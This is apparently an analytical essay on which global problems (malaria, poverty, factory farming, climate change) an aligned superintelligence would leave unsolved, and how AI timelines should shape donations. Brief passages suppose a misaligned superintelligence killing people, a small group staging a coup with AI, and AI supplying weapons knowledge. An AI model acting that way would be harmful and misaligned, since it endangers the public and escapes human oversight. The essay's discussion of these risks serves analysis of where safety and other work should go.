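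A shortage of money is a more ordinary obstacle. The world spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, less than half of the $9.3 billion target for the following year. Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programmes, warned of a massive resurgence of the disease (*Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025*, 2025).

Malaria looks like a problem that aligned superintelligence would solve after a delay. AI would help with nearly every part of solving it, and many countries have already met the remaining needs for consent, delivery and funding. WHO has certified 47 countries as malaria-free. But at the 2024 rate, about three million people would die during a five-year delay.

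### Extreme poverty

In 2025 the World Bank estimated that about 808 million people lived on less than $3 a day, its threshold for extreme poverty. If they are $1 a day below that threshold on average, closing the gap would take about $295 billion a year, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the world's income. Superintelligence could make this sum trivial by making rich countries much richer, but they have been able to afford it for decades and have not paid it.

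AI would help cash transfers reach the right people. In 2020 the government of Togo used phone records and satellite images to find poor residents and sent them money by mobile phone. A superintelligence could do this far more accurately and catch officials who stole from the scheme. It would have more trouble where gunmen take the money or the government won't let anyone send it. More than half of the extremely poor live in countries that the World Bank classes as fragile or affected by conflict.

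Growth could end poverty without permanent transfers, and Amodei makes the best-known forecast of how AI might produce that growth. He describes growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries as a "dream scenario", with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the natural spread of new technology. He notes that several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century after human planners made a few good choices, such as promoting exports. He thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match or exceed that rate.

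Amodei says this growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. His figure for sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000 per person, and China's is about $13,000, so African income would have to rise 6.5 times. At 20 per cent growth a year, that would take just over ten years. If he means growth in total output, it would take about twelve, because the population is growing by about 2.5 per cent a year. At 10 per cent growth per person it would take 20 years, and at 1.5 per cent, 126.

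In the same scenario, which he says won't happen by default, much of the rest of the developing world would pass the current American income of about $75,000 per person. Ten years of 20 per cent growth multiplies income by 6.2, so a country would have to start above $12,000 to reach that level. Mexico would reach it, but India, which starts at less than $3,000, would reach only about $17,000. That would still end extreme poverty in India if poor people shared in the growth.

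The East Asian record is good evidence that policy matters, but weaker evidence that poor countries mainly lack clever policies. Governments have been able to study South Korea's methods for decades, but few have managed to copy them. South Korea's rulers could make large firms meet export targets, for example, while many other governments depend on the firms they would have to discipline. Economists still disagree about which policies worked, and with so few countries to compare, a superintelligence might not be able to settle the question quickly.

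Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about inventing technology, because economies are complex and involve many human constraints. He worries that corruption causes poverty, which causes more corruption. He also asks how governments could adopt AI advisers without losing the right to decide for themselves. He thinks some governments would welcome the advice and others would distrust it.

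Automation may also stop poor countries from growing through low-wage manufacturing the way East Asia did. Suppose sewing a shirt costs $5 in wages in the United States and 50 cents in Bangladesh, and shipping costs $1. The Bangladeshi shirt is $3.50 cheaper, so the factory goes to Bangladesh, where workers learn skills and spend their wages. If a robot can sew the shirt for 40 cents anywhere, it is cheapest to put the robot near the customer. Bangladesh's roughly four million garment workers could then lose their jobs, and countries that have not industrialised might never get the factories.

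Exporting services would not be a safe alternative. The Philippines earns a large income from call centres, and a capable AI could answer those calls instead. Poor countries would still have minerals, farmland and tourism to sell, and their people would benefit from cheap imports and free medical advice. But a ruler who earned enough from automated mines would depend less on his citizens' work and taxes. He would then have less reason to govern well, which is already a problem in several oil-rich states.

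Amodei is more hopeful about health. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He cites the campaigns that ended smallpox and nearly ended polio, and says this would take a huge effort from charities and governments. The malaria vaccine rollout suggests that his guess is possible but optimistic. WHO recommended RTS,S in 2021. According to The ICIR, by April 2026, 25 countries were introducing malaria vaccines to protect 10 million children a year. That is fast by past standards, but the vaccines had generous foreign funding, and most children at Cameroon's clinics still dropped out before the fourth dose.

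By this test, AI would reduce poverty most where people are safe and their government is competent. It might end extreme poverty there within a decade or two. In a country at war, that could take as long as the war lasts, and the transfers that would help in the meantime depend on foreign donors, who may stop paying.

### Factory farming

People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Most are chickens, and most of those live in crowded sheds. Cultured meat, grown from animal cells in tanks, could replace these animals if it became cheap and good enough. A burger made this way cost about $330,000 in 2013. In 2021 the engineer David Humbird estimated that large plants could cut the cost to about $37 a kilogram, still many times the price of chicken.

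AI could help a great deal with the remaining science, such as finding cheaper nutrients for the cells and breeding cells that grow faster. The Rethink Priorities team originally argued that companies would still need years to build the factories. Michael, a commenter on the team's post, replied that AI could skip years of gradual improvement, design faster ways to build, and attract enormous investment. He guessed that companies might meet the demand within a couple of years.

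One of the post's co-authors agreed that the argument had "a really weak plank", no longer saw building production capacity as a significant bottleneck, and thought the main question was whether social and legal barriers would stop people switching to cultured meat. This may concede slightly too much. The world eats about 360 million tonnes of meat a year, and one published design for a cultured meat plant produces 10,000 tonnes. Replacing all meat would take 36,000 such plants, or about 50 new ones every day for two years. Robots that build robots might manage that, and AI could design larger plants, but at first the industry would probably need longer.

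Consumers may be a more lasting obstacle. Ellen Van Loo, Vincenzina Caputo and Jayson Lusk (2020) had about 1,800 Americans choose between different burgers at equal prices. Among those who chose one, 72 per cent picked farmed beef and 5 per cent picked cultured beef. In the researchers' model, farmed beef kept a majority even when the alternatives were half the price. This is fair evidence that people are reluctant at first, but few participants can have tasted cultured meat, and people often say they will refuse a new product they later buy. The author who conceded the point about capacity also wondered whether a very large price gap could change food culture quickly.

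Michael also suggested that people might become so rich that they could easily pay for farms that treat animals well. The author thought richer people would probably switch to higher-welfare meat, as many affluent customers already do, but was less confident about cultured meat. Growth could also make the problem worse, because people who escape poverty usually eat more meat. The average person in China eats roughly four times as much meat as in 1980. If Amodei's hopes for Africa came true, the number of chickens in sheds could rise by billions.

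AI also helps factory farming. A poultry company could use it to pack more birds into a shed, detect disease before it spreads and spend less on feed. Suppose this lowers the price of chicken by 30 per cent, and people buy about 0.7 per cent more for every 1 per cent fall in price. Consumption would rise by about 28 per cent. The industry could also use AI to lobby against new competitors such as cultured meat, and its lobbying is already succeeding in some places. Italy banned cultured meat in 2023, and at least seven American states have since banned or suspended its sale, although hardly any shops sold it.

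Aligned AI would not necessarily help farmed animals, because an aligned system does what its legitimate overseers intend, and animals are not among them. If it went by what people buy, it might conclude that they want cheap chicken and expand the industry as efficiently as it could. The Rethink Priorities team says that people who expect aligned AI to end factory farming are assuming it will have better morals than most people have shown.

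Voters' preferences about factory farming are less clear than shoppers'. In 2018 about 63 per cent of Californian voters supported a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals, and many of them bought such food themselves. But in 2022 about 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end intensive farming. An AI that followed voters' preferences might therefore improve conditions on farms without closing them, while one that followed shoppers' preferences might not even improve conditions.

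Factory farming is the problem among these four that superintelligence is most likely to leave unsolved. A cheap substitute for animal products could end it, perhaps within ten years. But AI could also make factory farms more profitable, and unlike malaria, factory farming benefits a wealthy industry and billions of customers. The outcome depends largely on what people come to think about animals.

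### Climate change

Clean technology has improved faster than most experts expected. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, 91 per cent of the large renewable power projects that opened in 2024 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant. Low-carbon sources supplied about 41 per cent of the world's electricity that year, and more than a fifth of new cars were electric.

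Emissions have nevertheless kept rising. The Global Carbon Project estimated that fossil fuels and cement produced about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, a record. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, and some emissions don't come from energy. More than half of cement's emissions come from the limestone itself, which releases carbon dioxide when heated. AI could help find other materials, but builders would have to test whether these last for decades.

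Amodei expects AI to make limiting climate change much cheaper by improving clean energy, carbon removal and cultured meat. He thinks the lower costs would answer many of the objections to climate action, though he accepts that progress doesn't depend on technology alone.

His argument is strongest for disputes about who should pay. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, but only $6 of that damage would fall within its borders. The world gains $150 from the cut, but the country loses $44, so it will wait for others to act. If AI lowered the cost to $20, the country would still lose $14. Once the cost falls below $6, the country gains by cutting emissions even if nobody else does. If the cost falls below zero, companies will cut emissions for profit, as has already happened with solar power in many places without a treaty.

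Existing coal plants weaken this argument. A company deciding what to build compares the full cost of a solar farm with the full cost of a coal plant, but a company that already owns a coal plant compares the solar farm with little more than the cost of coal. Many of Asia's coal plants are less than twenty years old and could run for another twenty. AI might make solar and batteries cheap enough to beat them, but until then somebody has to pay or force the owners to close them early.

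Politics also delays or blocks projects that would pay for themselves. The developers of SunZia, a power line that carries wind energy from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years getting permission to build it. The French government dropped a planned fuel tax in 2018 after weeks of violent protest, and the United States left the Paris climate agreement for a second time in January 2026. A superintelligence could find a better route for the line or design a tax that returns the money to poor drivers, but people along the route could still sue, and voters might not believe they would get the money.

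AI would also help oil companies find oil and extract it more cheaply, and running AI takes electricity. Data centres consumed about 1.5 per cent of the world's supply in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects their use to double by 2030.

Delay matters more for climate change than these percentages suggest, because warming depends on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that each trillion tonnes adds about 0.45 degrees Celsius. People emit about 42 billion tonnes a year, including emissions from deforestation, so ten more years at that rate would add about 0.2 degrees. Ending emissions would stop most further warming but would not reverse past warming.

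Reversing climate change would require removing carbon dioxide from the air, and physics sets a minimum for the energy this takes. Because only about 420 of every million molecules in air are carbon dioxide, separating out a tonne requires at least 120 kilowatt-hours. Present machines use about 2,000. Cooling the planet by 0.1 degrees would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes, if removing a tonne lowers the temperature as much as emitting one raises it.

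| Energy per tonne removed | Energy to remove 220 billion tonnes | Compared with world electricity output in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 kWh (present machines) | 440,000 TWh | About 14 years' output |
| 500 kWh (a much better design) | 110,000 TWh | About 3.5 years' output |
| 120 kWh (the physical minimum) | 26,000 TWh | Just under 1 year's output |

The energy limit is therefore serious but not decisive. With the better design, cooling the planet by 0.1 degrees over 20 years would take less than a fifth of the electricity the world now produces. That would be realistic if robots were building solar farms in deserts, but until fossil fuels were gone, the electricity would usually do more good by replacing coal.

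Building the machines would also take time. Stratos, a plant in Texas that is among the largest of its kind, is designed to capture 500,000 tonnes a year, about six minutes of the world's emissions. Removing 11 billion tonnes a year would take 22,000 plants of that size. Starting from that single plant, reaching that capacity would take more than 14 years if capacity doubled every year, and twice as long if it doubled every two years.

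Even at $100 a tonne, far below present prices, removing 220 billion tonnes would cost $22 trillion and produce nothing to sell. Each country would again prefer the others to pay. A much richer world might easily afford this, but, as with cash for the very poor, governments might still choose not to pay for it.

Planes could cool the planet within a year or two by spreading fine particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight, far more cheaply than cutting emissions would. A superintelligence might work out how to do this with few side effects. But if the flights stopped suddenly, the suppressed warming would return within years. Russia and Bangladesh might also want different temperatures, and better engineering could not settle that dispute over interests and values.

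Superintelligence would probably help end emissions sooner, mainly by making clean energy so cheap that the switch depends on fewer people's agreement. The damage would take longer to reverse, and some of it would be permanent. Cooling the planet would not bring back an extinct species or quickly rebuild an ice sheet.

### The binding limits compared

A problem's binding limit is the one that would most hold back a solution if an aligned superintelligence arrived. The verdicts below are judgements, and new evidence could overturn any of them.

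| Problem | Binding limit | Does it delay or prevent a solution? | Evidence that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | Funding, delivery and consent to new tools | Delays it, probably by years | A one-dose vaccine that protects children for years would shorten the delay. Resistance that repeatedly defeats new drugs, or more governments banning gene drives, would lengthen it. |
| Extreme poverty | War, bad government and donors' unwillingness to pay | Delays it in most countries and may prevent it in some | Fast growth in poor countries after factories automate would make the outlook better. Falling exports and shrinking aid would make it worse. |
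| Factory farming | Public attitudes to animals and the industry's political power | May prevent it | If most shoppers switched wherever cultured meat was cheaper, the limit would only delay a solution. Bans that survive a large price gap would confirm that it can prevent one. |
| Climate change | Politics and old equipment for ending emissions; energy, building time and payment for carbon removal | Delays both, and some damage is permanent | Owners closing young coal plants without subsidies would suggest a shorter delay. Carbon removal that stays near 2,000 kWh a tonne despite much better AI would suggest a longer one. |

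## How a limit changes the value of working on a problem now

A donor who accepts these conclusions knows roughly which problems might outlast superintelligence, but not how much a dollar spent on one of them today would achieve. That depends on when the benefits come and on what would have happened without her donation.

### Benefits before and after superintelligence

Suppose a programme yields a benefit of b a year until year H. Superintelligence arrives in year T and ends the problem with probability p. Benefits before T keep their full value. Later benefits count only if the problem still exists, so the donor multiplies them by (1 − p). If the programme starts to pay off in year S, before superintelligence arrives, it is worth

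V = b(T − S) + (1 − p)b(H − T)

If it starts to pay off only after T, its value is (1 − p)b(H − S).

Suppose T is eight years from now. Bednets that a charity buys today protect children in years 1 to 3 and then wear out, so superintelligence does not reduce their value, even if p is 1.

A programme that teaches small children and raises their earnings from year 10 to year 40 would be worth 30b without superintelligence. If superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of ending poverty where the children live, the programme is worth only 6b. If they live in a country whose wars and bad government would probably keep it poor even with superintelligence, that chance might be 10 per cent, and the programme would be worth 27b.

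The yearly benefit also differs between programmes. If a dollar spent on teaching produces a benefit of b in a year and a dollar spent on bednets produces 4b, three years of bednets are worth 12b.

| Superintelligence arrives | Teaching, p = 0.1 | Teaching, p = 0.8 | Bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | 27b | 6b | 12b |
| Year 20 | 28b | 14b | 12b |
| Year 30 | 29b | 22b | 12b |

When p is low, the arrival date hardly matters and teaching is always better. When p is 0.8, bednets are better only if superintelligence arrives before about the middle of year 18. If it arrives at year 8, bednets are better when p is above 0.6.

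Nobody knows T, so a donor should average over the possible dates instead of planning for the most likely one. Someone who thinks year 8 and year 30 are equally likely would value the teaching programme at 14b when p is 0.8. That is more than the bednets are worth, although there is a 50% chance that teaching would be worth only 6b.

The value of working on a problem now also depends on how long the benefits of superintelligence take to reach people after a company switches it on. In a discussion titled *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health*, one participant argues that donors should ask when AI will have improved the lives of the people a programme serves, because the gains from earlier technological revolutions often took a long time to reach the poor. If superintelligence arrives in year 8 but takes another ten years to reach the children's country,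 the teaching programme is worth 12.4b instead of 6b. Another participant answers that the Industrial Revolution probably did more for poor countries than any health programme, which may well be true but concerns the size of the gains rather than their speed.

### The example of deworming

Deworming is a real example of a slow programme. Pills that rid children of intestinal worms may raise their earnings as adults. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on how much good they do per dollar, assumes that this effect begins eight years after treatment and lasts 40 years. If superintelligence arrived in year 8 and p were 0.8, four-fifths of that income benefit would disappear.

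How a benefit is spread over time matters as well as how long it lasts. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* calculates that the effect of deworming on income shrinks by 12 per cent a year, which makes the 40-year total 60 per cent smaller than if the effect stayed constant. But more of a shrinking benefit comes in the early years, so the arrival of superintelligence reduces its value less. If superintelligence arrives ten years after the income gains begin, and p is 0.8, the constant benefit keeps 40 per cent of its value and the shrinking one about 78 per cent. The shrinking benefit is then about 22 per cent smaller than the constant one, rather than 60 per cent. Donors who expect superintelligence soon therefore have less reason to care whether the effect shrinks.

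p is harder to interpret for an income programme than for a malaria programme. Adults who took deworming pills as children would keep their extra earnings even if a cure for worms were found. Those earnings would lose value only if money matters less to people who have become rich, or if people stopped earning wages. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, if AI made Kenyans six times as rich, a fixed gain of $20 a year would be worth a sixth as much, but a 1 per cent rise in earnings would be worth the same as before, because it would be six times as many dollars. Either gain might fall to zero if machines did all the work.

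The post that opened the discussion of global health plans tentatively suggests that donors should be much less excited about deworming, mainly because nobody can predict what it would do for people in such a strange economy. That uncertainty is a reason to trust estimates of deworming's value less, but it doesn't show that the true value is lower.

### The difference that early work makes

The same reasons that make p low for a problem will often make a programme's yearly benefit small. For example, in a country where even superintelligence would struggle to end poverty, soldiers may burn down the school that a programme builds. The model leaves this out because it takes the yearly benefit as given. It therefore seems to favour resistant problems, where a low p preserves nearly all of a programme's later benefits.

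Early work matters to the extent that it raises the chance of solving a problem, given the AI that will come later. Suppose early work would solve the problem with probability q, and later AI would solve it with probability p, independently of the early work. Early work then raises the chance that the problem is solved from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), an increase of q(1 − p).

If the AI's chance of solving a problem, p, is low, then (1 − p) is close to 1, but people's chance, q, is probably low too, because obstacles that stop an AI tend to stop people. Assume for illustration that q is always a fifth of p.

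| Later AI's chance (p) | Chance of early work (q) | Difference early work makes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | About 1 percentage point |
| 50% | 10% | 5 percentage points |
| 95% | 19% | About 1 percentage point |

On this assumption, a nearly hopeless problem and a nearly certain success are equally poor places to work. Early work adds most where superintelligence would succeed about half the time. The ratio of one to five is invented, but any fixed ratio puts the peak in the same place. (The calculation covers only whether somebody eventually solves the problem. Relief that people get before then comes on top.)

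Working on a problem now is more valuable when people have something that later AI will lack. Often this is time. For example, linguists can record a dying language only while someone still speaks it.

The limit may also be legitimacy. Villagers who have worked with the same health team for ten years may accept a new kind of mosquito from that team but refuse it from a machine with better data. A superintelligence could answer their questions in an afternoon, but it couldn't have worked with them for those ten years. Such work can still fail, as Target Malaria's did when the government of Burkina Faso stopped it.

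Some choices that are open now will be much harder to change later. Hayley Clatterbuck of Rethink Priorities gives the example of a technology that would let AI make factory farming more efficient and more harmful. Efforts to ban it look much better once a donor takes AI into account. If a campaign had a 30 per cent chance of winning a ban today, but only a 5 per cent chance once companies had spent billions on the equipment, early work could raise the chance of a ban by up to 25 percentage points, even though factory farming is the most resistant of the four problems.

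Most resistant problems have no such opening. In the two communities' dispute over the hill, people today have no obvious advantage over a later mediator unless one side is about to seize the hill or build on it.

### Undercut and outweighed

A project that makes a large difference can still be the wrong one to fund if other work outweighs it, meaning that the other work would do more good with the same money. This is different from AI undercutting the project, which happens when AI removes the project's benefits. For example, superintelligence in year 8 doesn't undercut bednets at all, but other work could still outweigh them.

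The Rethink Priorities post, which argued against writing off every cause except AI, was almost entirely about undercutting. In the comments, a reader objected that this missed the main argument for working on AI, namely that AI matters far more than anything else. Clatterbuck replied that undercutting would indeed be unimportant if other projects were "never undercut but always outweighed", but she doubted that this was true in general. The reader agreed that AI undercuts some projects, but still thought it very plausible that AI work outweighs nearly all of them and saw no strong reason in the post to think otherwise.

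Showing that a project keeps its benefits doesn't show that it deserves funding, because the money might do more good elsewhere. A donor has to compare the project with the alternatives, and that comparison depends on a number nobody has measured.

If bednets save one life for every $5,000, $1 million saves 200 lives. If the same million, spent on AI safety, lowered the probability of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average. If it lowered the probability by one in 100 million, it would save 80. The two uses would save the same number of lives on average if the reduction were one in 40 million. No trial could measure an effect that small, so donors have to judge it from how AI companies and governments behave and from what earlier grants achieved.

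In the replies to Albert, a reader called simon says that no extra dollar or hour of his would have any expected effect on how advanced AI turns out, while global health offers plenty of useful things to do. Albert admits he has no good answer for the average donor, though he suggests some people could move into AI policy. An effect of exactly zero is hard to believe, since donations pay for safety researchers and for people who advise governments. But the effect could be negative. People worried about AI risk helped found both OpenAI and Anthropic, and some critics think competition between such companies has left less time for safety work.

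The reader who commented on the Rethink Priorities post also doubted that AI makes much other work more valuable. Clatterbuck answered with the example of restrictions on the ingredients for biological weapons. At present, she argues, most people who might want to make such a weapon don't know how, so the restrictions prevent few attacks. They would prevent many more if AI supplied the knowledge. Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack, only one knows how, and the restrictions would stop half of those who know how. The restrictions would then prevent half an attack on average. If AI raised the number who know how to 50, the same restrictions would prevent 25 attacks.

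Another commenter proposed a milder rule, under which advanced AI reduces the value of other causes by perhaps 50 to 90 per cent. Clatterbuck accepted that AI could remove a large part of many projects' value, but rejected any single percentage because AI raises the value of other projects. The model supports her view, because with superintelligence in year 8, bednets lose none of their value and the teaching programme loses 10 or 80 per cent, depending on p. Even an 80 per cent loss doesn't settle the ranking, because a project that was ten times as good as its rival would still be twice as good.

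Chris Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, argues in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (2026) that funders outside AI are barely preparing for AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do nearly any cognitive task about as well as people can. Conrad gives at least even odds that AGI or similarly transformative AI will arrive within six years. He compares his colleagues to the health and climate funders who didn't plan for Donald Trump's return to office, though it was about as likely as not, and who were unprepared when Trump cut foreign aid.

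A commenter found it strange to accept such a forecast and stay in another field. Conrad agreed that people in his position should consider moving, and said he was considering it himself. But he expects few to move, partly because their expertise is in their own field and an AI charity could instead hire someone with years of experience in AI. This is a stronger reason to keep people in a field than to keep money there, because a chicken welfare expert may be a poor judge of AI research, but her foundation's money would buy as much of it as anyone else's.

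### Fast-acting and slow-acting programmes

Tristan Cook (2022), in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, argues that the sooner donors who stay in global health or animal welfare expect AGI, the more they should spend on programmes that act fast, such as supplying pain relief or paying people to eat fewer animal products for a while. The benefits of slow programmes, such as education and animal welfare laws, start in the first year and continue for many years.

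Cook built a mathematical model of a funder that divides its money between fast and slow programmes and invests what it hasn't yet spent. Slow programmes build up a stock of benefits that gradually wears away. Each year's benefits from that stock count only if AGI has not yet arrived. In Cook's first example, AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. When he moves that date to 2030, the best plan is to spend more on fast programmes.

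A simplified version shows how soon AGI must come before fast programmes win. In both of his examples, the best fast programme does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. So if the slow programme yields 1 unit in its first year, the fast one yields 5 and then stops, while the slow one eventually yields 20. A benefit that shrinks by 5 per cent a year adds up to that total. If AGI has a constant chance h of arriving each year and wipes out all later benefits, the slow programme is worth

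1 / (1 − 0.95(1 − h))

This drops below 5 only when h exceeds about 16 per cent, which implies an even chance of AGI within about four years. If a fifth of the later benefits survive AGI, that threshold rises to about 79 per cent. Cook's full model also includes a 3 per cent discount for other risks. In that model, each extra dollar spent on one kind of programme does less good than the last, so his funder would spend some money on both kinds.

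Cook's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that slow programmes achieve nothing after AGI. He suggests in a footnote that by then everyone might be dead or living without scarcity. That reasoning may suit an education programme, but it suits his other example, an animal welfare law, badly, because such a law could matter more if AI made factory farming cheaper. He calls the model "not very robust" and says he made it for illustration.

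In August 2022, freedomandutility asked in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?* whether people working on other causes took forecasts of AGI's arrival into account. Someone who worked for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bednets, answered in a personal capacity that the forecasts made no difference to their daily work. Their job was to make bednet distributions more efficient and transparent, and AGI couldn't help with that yet. The foundation did follow vaccines, gene drives and new insecticides closely. Cook could accept all of this, since a bednet's benefits come within about three years.

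Another commenter replied to freedomandutility that health charities are right to ignore AGI because they serve as a hedge in case it never comes. This makes sense for a movement that already spends heavily on AI, since somebody should prepare for a future without AGI. But it gives a charity less reason to ignore the chance that AGI comes early when two of its programmes would do equally well without AGI and one produces its benefits sooner.

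Shorter timelines might also affect how quickly donors give. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), ScienceMon, a biologist who has pledged to give to charity, reasons that if superintelligence goes horribly, a donor won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and that if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need much help. ScienceMon sees both outcomes as reasons to give generously to global health now.

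Caleb Maresca replied that there are outcomes in between. For example, AI might take most people's jobs and make investors rich. Billions of people would then be in need, and a donor who had saved could help far more of them. Cook answered that money would most likely be useless after AGI. The two forecasts lead to opposite advice, and neither Maresca nor Cook can show that his is right. A donor could give most of the money now and keep some in case Maresca is right.

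A third participant, Jackson Wagner, had earlier objected that a funder who expects AGI soon and puts all its money into quick relief "almost seems like parody", because it could try to influence the transition instead. In reply to ScienceMon, he said he meant very large foundations and admired anyone who gave to effective health charities. Cook's model can't be used to test his claim that other work outweighs quick relief, because it includes only health and animal programmes.

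Cook also proposes that funders spend everything on fast programmes if they get a year's warning of AGI, but few could do so without preparation. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $418 million in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. One of its two main goals for the year was to expand its research staff and methods so that it could direct more money well. If doubling its grants takes that much work, then, as Cook recognises, a funder that wants to spend ten years' money in one would have to find the suppliers and health workers long before any warning.

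### Research that can wait and research that can't

Research is usually easier to defer than relief or advocacy. A new drug works equally well whoever discovers it, so a later AI could make up for much of the research people leave undone. But a child who needs a bednet in year 2 gains nothing from one in year 9. Advocates often have to act before a particular vote, and may lose it if they wait.

Early research gains the time between the date people get a result and the date AI would have reached it. Suppose people could finish a project in year 10. If AI arrives in year 8 and needs only days to do the same work, the human project gains nothing. This is likely for mathematics and for analysing existing records. Waiting for AI makes less sense when the work requires slow experiments. If the project includes a six-year trial that nobody can shorten, AI would finish in year 14, so people who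 started now would bring the benefit four years sooner.

Unfinished research might also be useful. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that people can give unfinished work to a later AI and ask it to continue. Without that starting point, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. His argument is about AI alignment research, but a half-finished theory of how poor countries grow could also give an AI a starting point.

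One critic of Nesov accepts that some progress is better than none, but guesses that short timelines make long projects about ten times less useful, because the researchers could be working on something urgent. The critic also warns that a mistaken theory could mislead the AI, and that researchers have an obvious motive to believe their own field still matters. Another commenter suggests putting off the engineering-heavy parts of a project until AI makes engineering cheap. Together, these replies support a smaller version of Nesov's idea, in which researchers could spend a few months writing down which questions matter and how to recognise a good answer, and leave the ten-year programme to AI.

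Some research has to be done now because people will use the results before superintelligence arrives. GiveWell needs to know this year which programmes work. If a $1 million study made $1 billion of grants 1 per cent more effective, it would do as much good as $10 million of extra grants. Legislators about to vote on cages for hens need to know now how much hens suffer in them.

Alignment research has the firmest deadline, because people can't safely leave it to a superintelligence that might be misaligned. They may be able to hand part of it to weaker AI systems, but then they need ways to check the results. Research on limiting AI persuasion, one of the neglected areas MacAskill wants more people to work on, would also help most before AI systems become much more persuasive.

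Data on slow processes have to be collected early for a different reason. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that much research on ageing consists of measuring the same people for many years. If doctors start now to test a group of fifty-year-olds every year, an AI that arrives in year 8 will have eight years of measurements, whereas if they wait for the AI to design a better study, the measurements will only begin then.

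## Where money and people should go: the rival answers

People who agree that doctors should start testing those fifty-year-olds now may still disagree about whether the next million dollars should pay for it. There are six general, rival answers to where that money should go. Each depends on a view of what AI will be able to do, so a donor who settles her own view will find some much easier to accept than others.

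### Make AI safe before anything else

The simplest answer is to devote nearly all money and people to preventing a misaligned superintelligence. This fits best with the belief that AI has few limits. A system that could cure every disease could probably also kill everyone, so any other gain would last only if the system were aligned. For example, a charity can't raise a girl's earnings at forty if a misaligned system kills her before then.

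Someone who expects strong limits on superintelligence has a little less to fear from it, because shortages of data, time and machinery would slow a hostile system as well as a helpful one. This is only partial comfort, since wrecking something usually takes less than building it.

Rethink Priorities replies that the argument holds in full only if AI is very likely to end humanity. If the chance is 10 per cent, work on health and animals still matters in the other 90 per cent of cases, and a programme whose benefits all come after superintelligence loses a tenth of its expected value. If the chance is 90 per cent, that programme loses nine tenths. Bednets that wear out before superintelligence arrives keep their full value in both cases.

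The team adds that a nuclear war would also make most present work pointless, yet hardly anyone thinks people should drop everything else to prevent one. The philosopher Toby Ord once put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and one in ten from AI. That hundredfold difference is a good reason to spend far more on AI risk, but not to spend everything on it. AI could also go badly without killing everyone, for example by entrenching a dictatorship or enlarging factory farming, and then earlier work on democracy or animal welfare might matter even more.

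This reply refutes the claim that other gains are moot, but the case for AI safety doesn't depend on that claim. The 10 per cent chance leaves bednets most of their value, but it also means 800 million expected deaths, so safety work could do more good than bednets even if it reduced the risk only very slightly.

It is harder to know whether money can buy even that much. The first million dollars may hire an excellent researcher who would otherwise have left the field, but the thousandth million may hire someone who adds nothing. Better safety methods might also lead companies to launch sooner. Suppose a company will launch a system as soon as the risk falls to 5 per cent. New methods would let it launch earlier, but the risk at launch would still be 5 per cent. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* similarly concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because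 selfish developers would accept larger risks than humanity should.

### Prepare for decisions that can't wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that everything depends on alignment. They expect AI to have few intellectual limits, but think that even an aligned superintelligence may arrive too late to help with some decisions, or be controlled by the wrong people.

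They accept that people can leave many tasks to AI. Searching for drug candidates by hand, for example, makes a difference only until AI does it much faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably arrive late. They would prepare now when at least one of three things is true:

1. The challenge will arrive before AI that can handle it.
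2. The challenge may arrive later, but a chance to deal with it will close before superintelligence can help.
3. Early work would make AI's help available sooner, spread it to more people, or improve the advice it gives.

Some challenges may arrive too early for superintelligence to solve. For example, a small group might stage a coup using AI well short of superintelligence. Nobody could then ask a later system to restore democracy, because the group would control that system.

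Opportunities to set rules can close early because precedents are hard to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost 60 years. Space could matter a lot if industry moves there, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's output. The first country to build on a large scale in space might dominate the others without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that take effect only once the space economy reaches, say, 1 per cent of the Earth's. They also suggest a temporary ban on sending settlement probes beyond the solar system, which would give people time to consult superintelligence before anyone claims other stars.

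Digital minds, meaning AI systems that may have experiences or interests of their own, raise a similar problem. Legislators may soon have to decide whether such systems can own property, refuse tasks or choose to be switched off. Giving each copy a vote would give most political power to whichever system copied itself fastest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work now is research on which rights would be desirable, because almost nobody has done it.

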